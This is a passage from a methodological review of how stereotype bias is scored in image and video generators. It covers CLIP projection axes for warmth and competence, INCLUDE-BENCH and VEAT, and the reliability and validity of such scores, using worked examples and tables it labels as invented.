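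0.80 × 0.6 + 0.60 × 0.8 = 0.96

0.96 × 0.6 + 0.28 × 0.8 = 0.80

The first portrait scores 0.16 higher on warmth. The competence score works the same way, but contrasts words such as "confident" and "smart" with words such as "lazy" and "ignorant".

If every embedding has length 1, the projection score equals VEAT's association score, computed with phrases instead of video clips and divided by the distance between the two averages. Schröder and colleagues proposed the same division to make raw association scores comparable. Unlike d, the projection score doesn't rise just because a generator's pictures are uniform.

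The scores are still hard to interpret. A score of zero does not mean a picture is neutral, because CLIP places texts and pictures in separate regions of its embedding space. Evaluators also cannot compare a picture's warmth score with its competence score, because the two axes come from different words. They can only compare different pictures' scores on the same axis.

### The evidence from text

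The method comes from research on text. In *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes*, Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2021) built warmth and competence axes from lists of words that psychologists associate with each dimension. They tested the axes on 3,159 other words. With the best embeddings, about 85% fell on the correct side of the warmth axis and 86% on that of the competence axis.

This test doesn't show that the two axes measure different things. Each word belonged to only one dimension, and a good–bad axis would probably also put "sincere" on the positive side and "stupid" on the negative side.

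A second, more informative test used 24 groups, such as nurses and engineers, that earlier psychological research had placed in one of the four combinations of warmth and competence. For each group, the researchers averaged the embeddings of words that crowd workers had supplied as stereotypes, such as "caring" for nurses. The average fell in the expected combination for 67% of the groups. Most of the groups belonged in a mixed combination, such as cold but competent, so a score that measured only pleasantness could have placed little more than a third of them correctly. The text version therefore seems to separate warmth from competence, at least roughly.

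That evidence may not carry over to pictures. Fraser and colleagues left out the names of groups because the embeddings of those names carry biases from the training text. A picture of a wheelchair user can't leave out the wheelchair, so whatever CLIP associates with wheelchairs affects the score. Some words are also more ambiguous in pictures. For example, CLIP could match the word "cold" to a snowy street.

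### Describing the picture first

The simplest way to score a description is to count words. Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models with Counterfactuals*, used sets of synthetic pictures that were nearly identical except for the person's race, gender or physique. They asked the vision-language model LLaVA for five keywords about each person and counted how many were on a list of competence words. White men made up 8% of the pictures but received the highest count 29% of the time. LLaVA produced 2.67 times as many competence words for pictures of white male engineers as for pictures of Black male engineers.

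Anyone can check a word count, but it ignores context, so "not confident" counts as confident. The word lists also have some odd entries because they were expanded automatically from a smaller set. For example, "brother" counts as a warm word and "follow" as a sign of low agency.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias*, projected whole descriptions instead. They built their axes from positive words only, such as "friendly" for warmth and "capable" for competence. Such words are all forms of praise, so the two axes probably overlap. If the cosine between the axes is c, and the plain projections are a for warmth and b for competence, their formula corrects for the overlap:

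corrected warmth = (a − c × b) / (1 − c²)

corrected competence = (b − c × a) / (1 − c²)

Suppose c is 0.6 and a description has plain scores of 0.5 for warmth and 0.3 for competence. The corrected scores are (0.5 − 0.18) / 0.64 = 0.5 for warmth and (0.3 − 0.3) / 0.64 = 0 for competence, so all of the apparent competence came from the warmth. INCLUDE-BENCH uses plain projections, so any overlap between its axes remains in its scores.

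However, the correction can create a false trade-off between warmth and competence, just as plain projection can create a false impression of general niceness. If embeddings varied equally in every direction, the plain scores in this example would correlate at 0.6 and the corrected scores at −0.6.

Choi and colleagues' results look like such a trade-off. All eight models they tested gave blue-toned pictures lower competence and higher warmth than red-toned ones. Most also gave men lower competence and higher warmth than women, the reverse of what surveys find. The formula could explain some of this. The scores also fit the models' vocabulary poorly, since the models linked "intellectual" and "responsibility" with men, and "graceful" and "elegant" with women.

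Choi and colleagues' scores hardly correlate with how positive a description is (0.014 for competence and 0.189 for warmth), which they consider an advantage. But the correlation for competence is so low that the score may be measuring something other than competence. For *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026) asked people to rate how social media posts portray politicians and social groups. Ratings of competence and of two parts of warmth, trust and sociability, correlated with the posts' sentiment at between 0.61 and 0.73. A lower correlation is reasonable for Choi and colleagues' scores, because political posts are more emotional than descriptions that a model has been told to write "objectively".

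Both studies looked for bias in the models that write the descriptions, so they kept the pictures alike. An evaluator of generators has to separate bias in the pictures from bias in the describing model. If the describing model calls white male engineers "skilled" more often than Black male engineers, it will make an even-handed generator look biased. Missing descriptions can also distort the result. In the study by Howard and colleagues, GPT-4 Vision refused to answer for more than 20% of the pictures of obese people, but for 2% or less of the pictures of young, old or skinny people.

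A language model could also rate each description directly, but this adds another source of error. Ayesh and colleagues found that none of the models they tested matched the human rating on a seven-point scale more than half the time. Competence was the hardest dimension for the models and the one people agreed on least.

### How INCLUDE-BENCH reads its own scores

Lichtenberg and colleagues gave 352 prompts to 17 generators and requested 20 pictures per prompt from each, 119,680 in total. Some prompts did not mention disability. The rest used seven terms for it, including "blind", "deaf", "mobility impaired" and the generic "disabled" and "impaired". Some prompts also included a place, such as a museum, or an activity, such as reading. Others included the person's gender, age or race.

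Pictures from the "mobility impaired", "disabled" and "impaired" prompts scored lowest on both warmth and competence, especially when the prompt gave no other details. Pictures of people with no stated disability scored highest on competence. Pictures of blind, deaf and deafblind people fell in between.

The paper concludes that generators reflect real-world stereotypes, but in surveys, disabled people usually score higher on warmth than on competence. Lichtenberg and colleagues acknowledge a related mismatch. *Disability stereotyping is shaped by stigma characteristics* reports that people see those with invisible disabilities as more competent but less warm than those with visible ones. In the generated pictures, people with sensory disabilities, which Lichtenberg and colleagues treat as invisible, scored higher than wheelchair users on both warmth and competence.

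The low warmth scores are consistent with other evidence. Implicit measures of human attitudes have linked disabled people with lower warmth as well as lower competence, and an earlier study of language models found the same pattern. The paper suggests that survey respondents may hide negative views because they want to give acceptable answers.

This could be true, although findings from implicit measures of disability stereotypes are themselves mixed. The larger problem is that the explanation lets almost any warmth score count as a success:

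| Result for disabled people, compared with non-disabled people | Human evidence that would match |
|---|---|
| Less competent, but as warm or warmer | Surveys |
| Less competent and less warm | Some implicit measures |
| More competent | Neither |

The competence score passed a real test, because a higher score for disabled people would have contradicted both the surveys and the implicit measures. The researchers did not test the warmth score this way, which would have required saying in advance whether they expected pictures to match surveys or implicit measures, and why.

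The surveys also suggest how the gaps in warmth and competence should compare in size. In the second study by Fiske and colleagues, the cluster that included disabled people scored 1.50 points lower on competence than the cluster that included middle-class people, but only 0.06 points lower on warmth. Pictures of disabled people could therefore score slightly lower on warmth and still fit the surveys, as long as they scored much lower on competence. An evaluator could compare the two gaps by dividing each one by the standard deviation of that score across all the pictures.

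We would also expect low scores for both warmth and competence if both measured general pleasantness. However, adding an activity to the prompt mainly raised competence, while adding a person's gender, age or race mainly raised warmth. The two scores are therefore not identical, but they could still overlap a lot.

Posture and age might also lower the competence score, even without a stereotype about disability. One of the negative words is "lazy", and CLIP may match it more closely to a seated person than to a standing one. The disabled people in the pictures were also much older than the non-disabled people. A useful control would be pictures of non-disabled people of the same age sitting in ordinary chairs. If they scored just as low, the wheelchair would not be the cause.

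No human raters, disabled or otherwise, checked the scores. Lichtenberg and colleagues say the benchmark was too large for disabled people to annotate, and they plan to involve them in future work. But ratings for a few hundred pictures would be enough to find out whether the scores correspond to anything people see.

### What CLIP responds to in a face

The best evidence on how CLIP scores faces comes from *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, an experiment on 18,000 synthetic faces in which race, gender, age, smile, lighting or pose changed one at a time. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) computed each face's similarity to phrases such as "a photo of a friendly person" and subtracted its similarity to the same phrase without the adjective.

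Smiling changed the results more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age did. Swapping one face for another of the same race and gender changed them the most. Two groups of portraits could therefore get different warmth scores because one group is better lit.

Some of these effects cancel out when an evaluator subtracts the score for one end of a dimension from the score for the other. The table shows how CLIP's similarity scores for positive traits correlated with its scores for their opposites as each feature changed. Agency covers traits such as "powerful" and "powerless", and communion covers traits such as "friendly" and "unfriendly".

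| Feature that changed | Agency | Communion |
|---|---|---|
| Smile | −0.99 | −0.54 (not significant) |
| Lighting | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Pose | 0.99 | 0.98 |

When lighting and pose changed, CLIP's similarity scores for opposite traits rose and fell together. An evenly lit face scored higher on both "friendly" and "unfriendly", as if all its traits had become easier to read. An axis with two ends subtracts one score from the other, so if better lighting raises both by 0.02, the effect cancels out. If it raises one by 0.03 and the other by 0.02, a difference of 0.01 remains. An axis made only from positive words would count the whole increase as warmth.

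A smile doesn't cancel out in this way. For warmth it probably shouldn't, because smiling people look warmer to human viewers too. But smiling also changed CLIP's competence scores. The effect was largest for Black women, who had the lowest competence score of any group when they smiled least and the highest when they smiled most. A generator that gives one group bigger smiles, as DALL·E 3 does with women, could therefore raise that group's competence score without making anyone look more skilled.

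Age could affect the INCLUDE-BENCH results directly. In the experiment, competence scores fell with age for white and Black women but stayed roughly constant for men. INCLUDE-BENCH's mobility prompts over-represented older white women most, so some of the low competence scores may reflect CLIP's treatment of older women. This is only a hypothesis, because INCLUDE-BENCH used a larger version of CLIP, and size can affect bias in either direction. In *Data Matters Most*, larger encoders had less gender skew in CLIP but more in OpenCLIP, a version trained on different data.

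Hausladen and colleagues also found that, in CLIP, words from opposite ends of a dimension were not significantly less similar than words from the same end. "Friendly" and "unfriendly" are both about friendliness, so subtracting one embedding from the other removes most of what they contain. The small difference that remains may partly reflect how common or formal the words are. Dividing by its length then scales up any such effects along with the real signal.

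CLIP's judgements of faces overlap with people's. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) compared 43 CLIP models' impressions of faces with people's. According to the summary in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), the study covered 34 attributes and 1,004 faces, and the models matched people best on attributes where human raters agreed with each other. CLIP also learned impressions of traits that nobody can see in a face, such as trustworthiness.

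This is encouraging for anyone who wants to predict first impressions, but it also means the scoring can be circular. Wolfe and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP to encode its prompts, inherits these biases. If CLIP also scores the picture, the same mistaken association can enter twice, and the score would then confirm a stereotype that human viewers might not notice.

### The missing test

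An evaluator could test whether the scores measure warmth and competence by rating both traits in the same pictures with projection, scored descriptions and human ratings. Psychologists call this a multitrait-multimethod design. Each picture gets six scores, and the evaluator calculates the correlation between every pair of scores across the pictures.

The correlations in the next two tables are invented. The first table shows a case where the software works. W stands for warmth and C for competence. Bold marks correlations between different methods meant to measure the same trait.

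**Invented results if the scores are valid**

| | W, projection | C, projection | W, description | C, description | W, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, projection | 0.40 | | | | |
| W, description | **0.53** | 0.26 | | | |
| C, description | 0.25 | **0.49** | 0.36 | | |
| W, human | **0.60** | 0.30 | **0.64** | 0.30 | |
| C, human | 0.28 | **0.56** | 0.30 | **0.56** | 0.45 |

The software's warmth scores correlate at 0.60 and 0.64 with human warmth ratings, but at only 0.28 and 0.30 with human competence ratings. Every bold correlation is higher than the correlation between warmth and competence within any one method, even though scores from the same method share errors.

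In the second table, the software measures only how pleasant a picture looks, while the human ratings distinguish warmth from competence as well as before.

**Invented results if the software measures only pleasantness**

| | W, projection | C, projection | W, description | C, description | W, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, projection | 0.71 | | | | |
| W, description | **0.60** | 0.60 | | | |
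| C, description | 0.60 | **0.60** | 0.74 | | |
| W, human | **0.53** | 0.53 | **0.56** | 0.56 | |
| C, human | 0.45 | **0.45** | 0.48 | **0.48** | 0.45 |

The bold numbers are nearly as high as before. But projected warmth and projected competence both correlate with human warmth ratings at 0.53, so the software's warmth score tracks those ratings no better than its competence score does. An evaluator who reported only the warmth score's correlation would seem to have validated that score.

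Real human ratings may separate the traits less cleanly than in these tables. In the posts studied by Ayesh and colleagues, trust correlated with sociability at 0.79, and each correlated with competence at 0.67 or 0.68. Noise in the ratings makes even these figures too low. The researchers split the raters into two halves and compared the results, which gave correlations of 0.76 for trust and 0.56 for competence. By the standard formula, 2r/(1 + r), the reliability of all the raters together is about 0.86 for trust and 0.72 for competence. The correlation between trust and competence without the noise would then be

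0.67 / √(0.86 × 0.72) ≈ 0.85

Evaluations should compare how well software and people distinguish warmth from competence in the same pictures. If people tend to give a portrait similar scores on both, it would be unfair to demand that software keep them far apart.

The high correlation may be specific to political posts, whose writers tend to praise or condemn someone altogether. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) had six language models rate people from 34 regions on separate warmth and competence traits. The two scores correlated negatively in all six models (−0.56 to −0.16). They would not correlate negatively if both measured only pleasantness.

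The test should therefore include plenty of pictures in which warmth and competence differ, such as a stern surgeon or a friendly but clumsy waiter. If it contained only cheerful professionals and miserable-looking people in poverty, even perfectly accurate warmth and competence scores would rise and fall together. With about 300 pictures, a correlation near 0.30 has a margin of error of roughly 0.10 either way, which is small enough to tell the two invented tables apart.

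The politeness that may distort surveys could also affect human ratings of disabled people's portraits. Edited pairs of pictures would help. Chen, Huang and colleagues, in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, change only the face in a photograph, so clothing and background stay the same. An evaluator could similarly replace a wheelchair with an ordinary chair and show each rater only one version. The evaluator should include disabled people among the raters and report their ratings separately, because an overall average could hide that they find a portrayal demeaning when others find it heartwarming.

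## How repeatable are the scores?

Random noise is a smaller problem for generators than for people taking the IAT, because an evaluator can rerun a generator as often as necessary. But the score may also depend on the prompt, scene, encoder and model version used in each run.

| What changes | How an evaluator can detect its effect |
|---|---|
| Random seed | Run the same prompts with new seeds |
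| Prompt wording | Run several phrasings with the same meaning, and compare them with reruns of one phrasing |
| Scene | Put the same subject in several places and activities |
| Encoder | Score the same pictures with encoders trained on different data |
| Coder | Have a second person or program label the same pictures |
| Platform update | Rerun a fixed set of prompts on a schedule, and record the date and model version |
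| Hidden prompt rewriting | Switch the rewriting off, or save the rewritten prompt, where the platform allows it |

Unlike the other causes of score changes, a platform update can make the generator itself more or less stereotyped, so a different score after an update may be correct.

### Sampling error

Suppose an evaluator generates n pictures from one prompt and counts the men. If p is the true share of men, the approximate 95% margin of error is

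margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a true share of 50% and 12 pictures, this gives 1.96 × √(0.25/12), or 28 percentage points.

| Pictures | Margin at a 50% share | Where this number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 28 points | Portraits per trait in the study by Fraser and colleagues |
| 30 | 18 points | Clips per set in VEAT |
| 64 | 12 points | Portraits per prompt in the study by Weinmann and colleagues |
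| 384 | 5 points | Number needed for a 5-point margin |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many pictures. Comparing two shares takes even more, because both contain error. With 64 pictures in each group, the margin for a difference is about 17 points. Weinmann and colleagues generated their portraits in two waves four weeks apart. If they split each prompt's 64 pictures evenly between the waves, the margin for a change was almost 25 points, so they could have missed a moderate effect of an update.

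The margin-of-error formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. Stable Diffusion drew no women in 64 pictures of "a competent person", so the formula gives a margin of zero. But a generator that draws women 4% of the time would still draw none in 64 pictures about 7% of the time.

Dai and colleagues measured how well the lean of a scene on one seed predicts its lean on another, and found a correlation of 0.62. The standard formula for combining tests gives the reliability of an average over three seeds:

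(3 × 0.62) / (1 + 2 × 0.62) ≈ 0.83

That reliability is good for three pictures. However, the sample included both scenes kept in the benchmark and scenes rejected from it, and the two groups differ widely, so reliability within the benchmark is probably lower.

The average lean of the kept scenes also fell from 1.73 to 1.20 with new seeds. We would expect a drop when researchers select scenes for high scores, because some scenes score high by luck. Anyone who screens thousands of prompts and reports the worst ones should therefore measure those again with new seeds.

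### More pictures or more prompts?

Generalizability theory, a framework from psychological testing, separates the sources of error in a score. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) describes its two stages. Researchers first define which observations can acceptably substitute for one another and estimate how much each source contributes to the variance. They then use a "decision study" to project how reliable other designs would be.

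For a generator, the simplest version has two sources of error:

variance of the score = (variance between prompts / number of prompts) + (variance between images / total number of images)

Suppose that the share of men varies between equally reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is a variance of 0.01. For shares near 50%, the variance between images from one prompt is about 0.24. The margins are then:

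| Prompts | Images per prompt | Total images | Variance of the score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 0.0100 + 0.0080 | 26 points |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.0100 + 0.0024 | 22 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0100 + 0.0002 | 20 points |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.0020 + 0.0024 | 13 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.0010 + 0.0024 | 11 points |

Ten wordings with ten images each give a much smaller margin than one wording with 1,000 images. More images shrink only the second term, so with a single wording the margin never falls below about 20 points.

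Testing only one prompt can also make scores look more reliable than they are. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains why for essay prompts. If everyone answers the same prompt, its particular effects on their scores count as true differences between writers instead of error.

The same can happen when ranking generators. Suppose the generators' true scores have a variance of 0.02, and differences in how each generator responds to wording add 0.01. With 100 images from one prompt, sampling noise brings the total variance to 0.0324. Rerunning that prompt would reproduce 0.03 of this, for a reliability of 0.93. But most users care about whether the ranking holds for other wordings, and only 0.02 would carry over to those, for a reliability of 0.62. Using ten prompts with ten images each would raise that to 0.85.

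*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) tested this kind of design on real data from text models. It presented 200 statements about stereotypes to eight language models using 401 templates, which varied the task, assigned role, perspective, sentiment and wording. It then simulated audits limited to 200 responses per model and compared each audit's score with the average over 360 of the templates.

| How the audit spent 200 responses | Average error | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
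|---|---|---|
| All on one template | 10.63 points | 20.6% |
| Spread at random | 1.86 points | 4.8% |
| Spread evenly over 18 conditions | 1.75 points | 5.5% |

Almost all the improvement came from spreading the responses across conditions, and careful balancing added little. The comparison favours broad audits because the reference was an average over all the conditions. Spreading the responses would help less in an audit of how a model answers only one kind of question.

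Gan and colleagues also repeated questions without changing the wording, a control that studies of image generators need. When they rephrased a question in three ways, the answer changed for 10.5% of the combinations of model and statement. But 6.3% of the answers changed when they asked the identical question three times, so more than half of the apparent sensitivity to wording was noise.

### What a permutation p-value leaves out

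VEAT's permutation test does not account for the effect of prompt wording when all 30 clips in a group come from one prompt, so it can produce false positives.

Suppose two groups have the same average association score across all reasonable wordings. Individual clips vary with a standard deviation of 0.01, and each wording shifts its whole set of clips by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.005. For 30 clips a side, the variation between clips produces a standard error of

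0.01 × √(2/30) ≈ 0.0026

However, the difference in wording typically separates the groups by 0.005 × √2, or about 0.0071. VEAT's one-sided test at the 5% level would then be significant about 29% of the time. Generating more clips would raise this rate, because the test would become more sensitive to the difference caused by the wordings.

A better test shuffles whole prompts between the two groups. Sun and colleagues compared male and female terms using five words per group and six clips per word. There are 252 ways to divide ten words into two groups of five, which is enough for a test. With one prompt per group there are only two ways, so no p-value can support a claim about wordings in general.

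### How much wording matters

Sun and colleagues mention in an appendix that adding the word "working" to their prompts produced videos more strongly associated with men than those from the template they adopted. They give no figures, but this suggests that VEAT's gender scores for occupations depend partly on the template.

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) measured wording effects more systematically. They generated 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion, using five phrasings such as "a photo of a nurse" and "a headshot of a nurse". For each occupation, they calculated the standard deviation of the share of men across the five phrasings. It averaged 9.6 to 13.3 percentage points, depending on the version.

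These figures include sampling error, because each phrasing had only 20 pictures. At a true share of 50%, 20 pictures alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points. (Gupta and Brown used the same seeds for every phrasing, which may have reduced the noise.) To isolate the effect of wording, an evaluator can subtract the expected sampling variance. If the observed standard deviation were 15 points, the calculation would be

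√(15² − 11.2²) ≈ 10 points

Sampling error could also explain the finding that occupations historically dominated by women were more sensitive to wording. The generators drew almost only men for several of the male-dominated occupations. When 98% of the people drawn are men, sampling produces a standard deviation of only 3 points, so those occupations would look more stable even if wording had no effect.

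Balestri's four neutral prompts, such as "someone" and "a human being", provide the clearest evidence that wording matters. GPT Image's share of men has a standard deviation of about 33 percentage points across the four. With 400 pictures per phrase, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of at most 2.5 points. The 10 points in the earlier example may therefore be too low for some prompts.

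Averaging over prompt wordings works only if the evaluator selects them fairly. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) describes a program that searches for occupation prompts likely to produce men. At its strongest setting, the program almost eliminated prompts that mostly produce women. A person choosing wordings by hand could skew a score in the same way, so it would be safer to finalize the list before generating any pictures.

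### Do biases persist when the scene changes?

In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) tested this with 66,240 pictures of people in 92 occupations, made by four generators. They prompted for each occupation with no setting, in a related setting (such as a doctor in a clinic) and in an unrelated one (such as a supermarket). A vision-language model then labelled 30 features of each picture.

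Strong gender associations changed little between settings. All four generators drew women in at least 98% of pictures of dancers and men in at least 94% of pictures of mechanics, and these shares changed by no more than 8 points. But the researchers chose these examples to illustrate persistence, and we can infer little from them about occupations with a more even mix of men and women.

Three people identified the most common label in each of 120 sets of ten pictures. They agreed closely with one another (Fleiss' kappa of 0.89) and with the software (Cohen's kappa of 0.82). This agreement supports the software's labels for whole sets more than its labels for single pictures. In a separate test with explicit requests for gender and skin tone, the software's label matched the requested gender at least 99% of the time. For skin tone, the match ranged from 50% to 100% depending on the generator,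 although some mismatches could be pictures in which the generator ignored the request.

Kolli and colleagues' main summary statistic measures how far one label dominates, from 0 (all labels equally common) to 1 (only one label). Whether it rises or falls can depend on how they combine the occupations. In unrelated settings, it rose from 0.452 to 0.499 when they pooled all the occupations, but fell from 0.724 to 0.694 when they calculated it for each occupation and averaged the results.

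Suppose, for example, that a generator draws only women as nurses and only men as mechanics. The pooled pictures are half men, so the pooled score is 0, while each occupation scores 1. When the pictures are set in a park, the generator draws 80% men for both occupations. The pooled score rises to 0.28, while the average score for single occupations falls from 1 to 0.28. The rise in the pooled score therefore does not mean that occupational stereotypes grew stronger. Kolli and colleagues interpret the rise as a pull towards a shared default.

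They also report that 93.3% of associations did not change significantly when they reworded the prompts or swapped one location or activity for another. This is weak evidence of stability because the average label appeared in only about 1% of pictures, and a test can rarely detect a change in something so uncommon.

Dai and colleagues found much less stability. Using Stable Diffusion 3, they compared a full scene with the plain template "a photo of" the subject for 246 subjects. The average squared difference in lean was 0.198, about twice the 0.095 they would expect if the setting had no effect. Some scenes contained a textual clue to one side of the stereotype, but the average was still 0.167 for the 86 subjects whose scenes had none.

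The two results are compatible. A generator that draws nearly all mechanics as men may do so in any scene, while a weaker gender skew can disappear or reverse when the scene changes. Template prompts therefore seem adequate for finding the most extreme associations, but not for ranking the rest.

### Hidden rewriting and new versions

Many recent generators use a language model to interpret the prompt, often with fixed instructions, called a system prompt, that the user may never see. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* found weaker gender associations in the text embeddings of open models when these instructions were removed. The study also decoded the embeddings back into words. For prompts that named only an occupation, the people described in the decoded text matched those in the pictures 64% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would match by chance,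 but it suggests that some of the bias enters before image generation begins.

An outside evaluator usually can't run this test on a commercial product. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, found that DALL-E 3 favoured women, and they suggest that this may be because OpenAI had altered their prompts. If so, their scores describe the product as users experience it, which is useful, but a change to the rewriting could suddenly alter the scores even if the image model stayed the same.

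New versions can also change how generators rank. Gupta and Brown gave the four versions of Stable Diffusion identical prompts and seeds, and used software to classify gender:

| Version | Men in all pictures | Average distance from 50% across occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 points |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 81.0% | 32.5 points |
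| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 points |

The newest version is the least biased by the first measure, but the oldest version is narrowly the least biased by the second. Stable Diffusion 3 drew more women as teachers and social workers, which lowered the overall share of men, but the share of men among its pilots rose to 98%.

Stable Diffusion XL is worst on both measures. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025) also gives it a slightly higher bias score than Stable Diffusion 3 (0.752 against 0.730). However, Gupta and Brown generated every picture at 512 × 512 pixels, whereas Kolli and colleagues give the native resolution of Stable Diffusion XL as 1,024 × 1,024, so some of the difference between versions could come from running that model outside its normal settings.

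### Changing the encoder or the judge

The T2IAT and VEAT papers each tested only one generator, so neither measure has a published ranking of generators to retest. Evidence about encoders has to come from related work.

Dai and colleagues again provide the closest comparison. They scored the same pictures with CLIP and with two vision-language models acting as judges. CLIP's measure of the lean towards the stereotype correlated with the judges' measures at only 0.22 and 0.25, and the judges' measures correlated with each other at 0.45. These correlations cover only scenes that the judges had helped to select, which probably lowers them. All three measures showed an average lean towards the stereotype, but they differed on where it was strongest. For scenes about age, the effect size was 0.77 with one judge and 0.08 with CLIP.

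In another comparison, the choice of judge affected the level of the score but not its direction. Qwen3-VL labeled 52.5% of the neutral pictures as stereotypical, and GPT-5.4 labeled 37.0%. The gap arose because GPT-5.4 answered "neither" more often; the two judges chose opposite attributes for only 0.8% of pictures. Evaluators should therefore compare generators only on scores from the same judge.

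Rankings change less than the scores themselves when the judge changes, but the evidence is thin. Dai and colleagues had a third judge, InternVL3, rescore four generators on 297 scenes. Its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.80 with the original, where 1 means the same order, but with only four generators, chance would produce a correlation at least that high one time in six. Only the bottom two, Stable Diffusion 3 and Nano Banana 2, changed places. Dai and colleagues point out that these two were nearly tied on the full benchmark, but on the 297 shared scenes the original judge had put them 0.24 apart, the largest gap between neighbours in its ranking.

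Studies of other qualities differ on whether changing the scoring method changes the rankings. *IGenBench* (2026) tested how accurately ten generators draw infographics, and the rankings from three judges correlated at 0.95 or higher. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) compared text generators using five encoders and four formulas for the distance between sets of texts. Changing the formula hardly affected the ranking (an average correlation of 0.97), but changing the encoder moved several generators substantially. If the same holds for association scores, the formula for d may affect rankings less than the choice of CLIP model.

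Scores can conflict even when they come from the same encoder. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024) applied association tests to CLIP's text and image embeddings. The gender-science association was large and negative in the text embeddings, but small, positive and not significant in the image embeddings. A score that compares images with phrases, as in INCLUDE-BENCH, could therefore differ from one that compares images with images.

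An evaluator could measure how much the scores depend on the encoder by scoring several generators with several encoders. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) uses a statistic for language models that would work here. It divides the variation specific to a pairing of model and instrument (here, generator and encoder) by the sum of that variation and the variation between models that is consistent across instruments. A value near 1 means that the score describes the pairing rather than the model. The encoders should have different training data, since *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) links an encoder's biases to its training data.

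### A repeatable score can still be wrong

Low reliability limits validity because random error weakens a score's correlation with other variables. A score with a reliability of 0.62 cannot be expected to correlate above √0.62, or about 0.79, with any outcome. Higher reliability raises this limit but does not show that the score measures the right thing.

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, give an extreme example from text analysis. They had a language model rate 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation on AI, five times each, for concern about safety, concern about rights and the importance of explainable AI. The five runs agreed almost perfectly (reliability above 0.99), but the ratings correlated at only 0.03 to 0.18 with the same organisations' survey answers. Organisations may write differently in public than they answer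 in a survey, so the ratings could still describe the submissions well, but they cannot replace the survey answers.

VEAT's original gender score for doctors has the same problem. With 3,000 clips instead of 30, its margin of error would be much smaller, but the score would probably still be close to zero, even though nearly all the doctors were men.

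## Do the scores predict harm or add to counting who appears?

A stereotype score could predict real-world demographics, a model's behaviour in other tasks, or the effect of its pictures on viewers. Researchers have the most evidence about demographics, but predicting those tells us the least about harm. Several experiments have found that pictures can shift viewers' beliefs, but the experimenters described the pictures by counting the men and women in them and did not use association scores.

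### Workforces and award winners

VEAT's scores track official statistics closely. Sun and colleagues compared the scores for 17 occupations with 2024 US workforce figures, and the scores for seven awards (six Nobel Prizes and the Turing Award for computing) with lists of past winners. The last column of the table gives the correlation an evaluator would get without any videos, by sorting the occupations or awards into two groups and scoring one group 1 and the other 0.

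| Statistic | Correlation with VEAT | Correlation with a two-way split |
|---|---|---|
| Share of men in 17 occupations | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Share of white people in 17 occupations | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Share of men among winners of 7 awards | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Share of non-Black people among winners of 7 awards | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The splits in the first three rows use Sun and colleagues' labels: jobs stereotyped as female against the rest, jobs stereotyped as Black against the rest, and science and technology awards against the other two. The split in the last row, the Nobel Peace Prize against the other six awards, was chosen after the results were known. VEAT does a little better than the split in two rows and worse in the other two.

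The splits do so well because the statistics cluster into groups. Sun and colleagues picked occupations with known stereotypes, and the five jobs they labelled as Black are 55% to 63% white, while the other twelve are 69% to 86% white. The ten themes in VEAT's pleasantness check had the same problem.

The correlation of 0.99 is the least informative of the four:

| Award | Black winners | All winners | Non-Black share |
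|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel Peace Prize | 12 | 111 | 89.2% |
| Nobel Prize in Literature | 4 | 121 | 96.7% |
| Nobel Prize in Economic Sciences | 1 | 96 | 99.0% |
| Nobel Prize in Medicine | 0 | 229 | 100% |
| Nobel Prize in Physics | 0 | 226 | 100% |
| Nobel Prize in Chemistry | 0 | 195 | 100% |
| Turing Award | 0 | 79 | 100% |

Four awards have no Black winners, so VEAT has no difference among them to predict. The Peace Prize alone accounts for 78% of the variation in the last column. The 0.99 therefore mostly reflects that Sora's clips of Peace Prize winners looked less white than its clips of scientists.

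Even a correlation based on better data would not show whether a generator exaggerates reality. Suppose that men hold 30%, 50% and 70% of the jobs in three occupations, and that three generators draw these shares of men:

| Real share of men | Generator A | Generator B | Generator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 70% | 70% | 100% | 100% |

All three generators' outputs correlate perfectly with the real shares, but Generator A matches the workforce, B turns moderate differences into absolute ones, and C draws hardly any women.

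Sora's clips leaned towards European Americans for the five jobs labelled as white (a mean d of 0.93) and also, more weakly, for the five labelled as Black (0.27). That order matches the workforce, but we cannot tell whether the size of the lean does, because d is not a share and we cannot subtract it from a workforce percentage.

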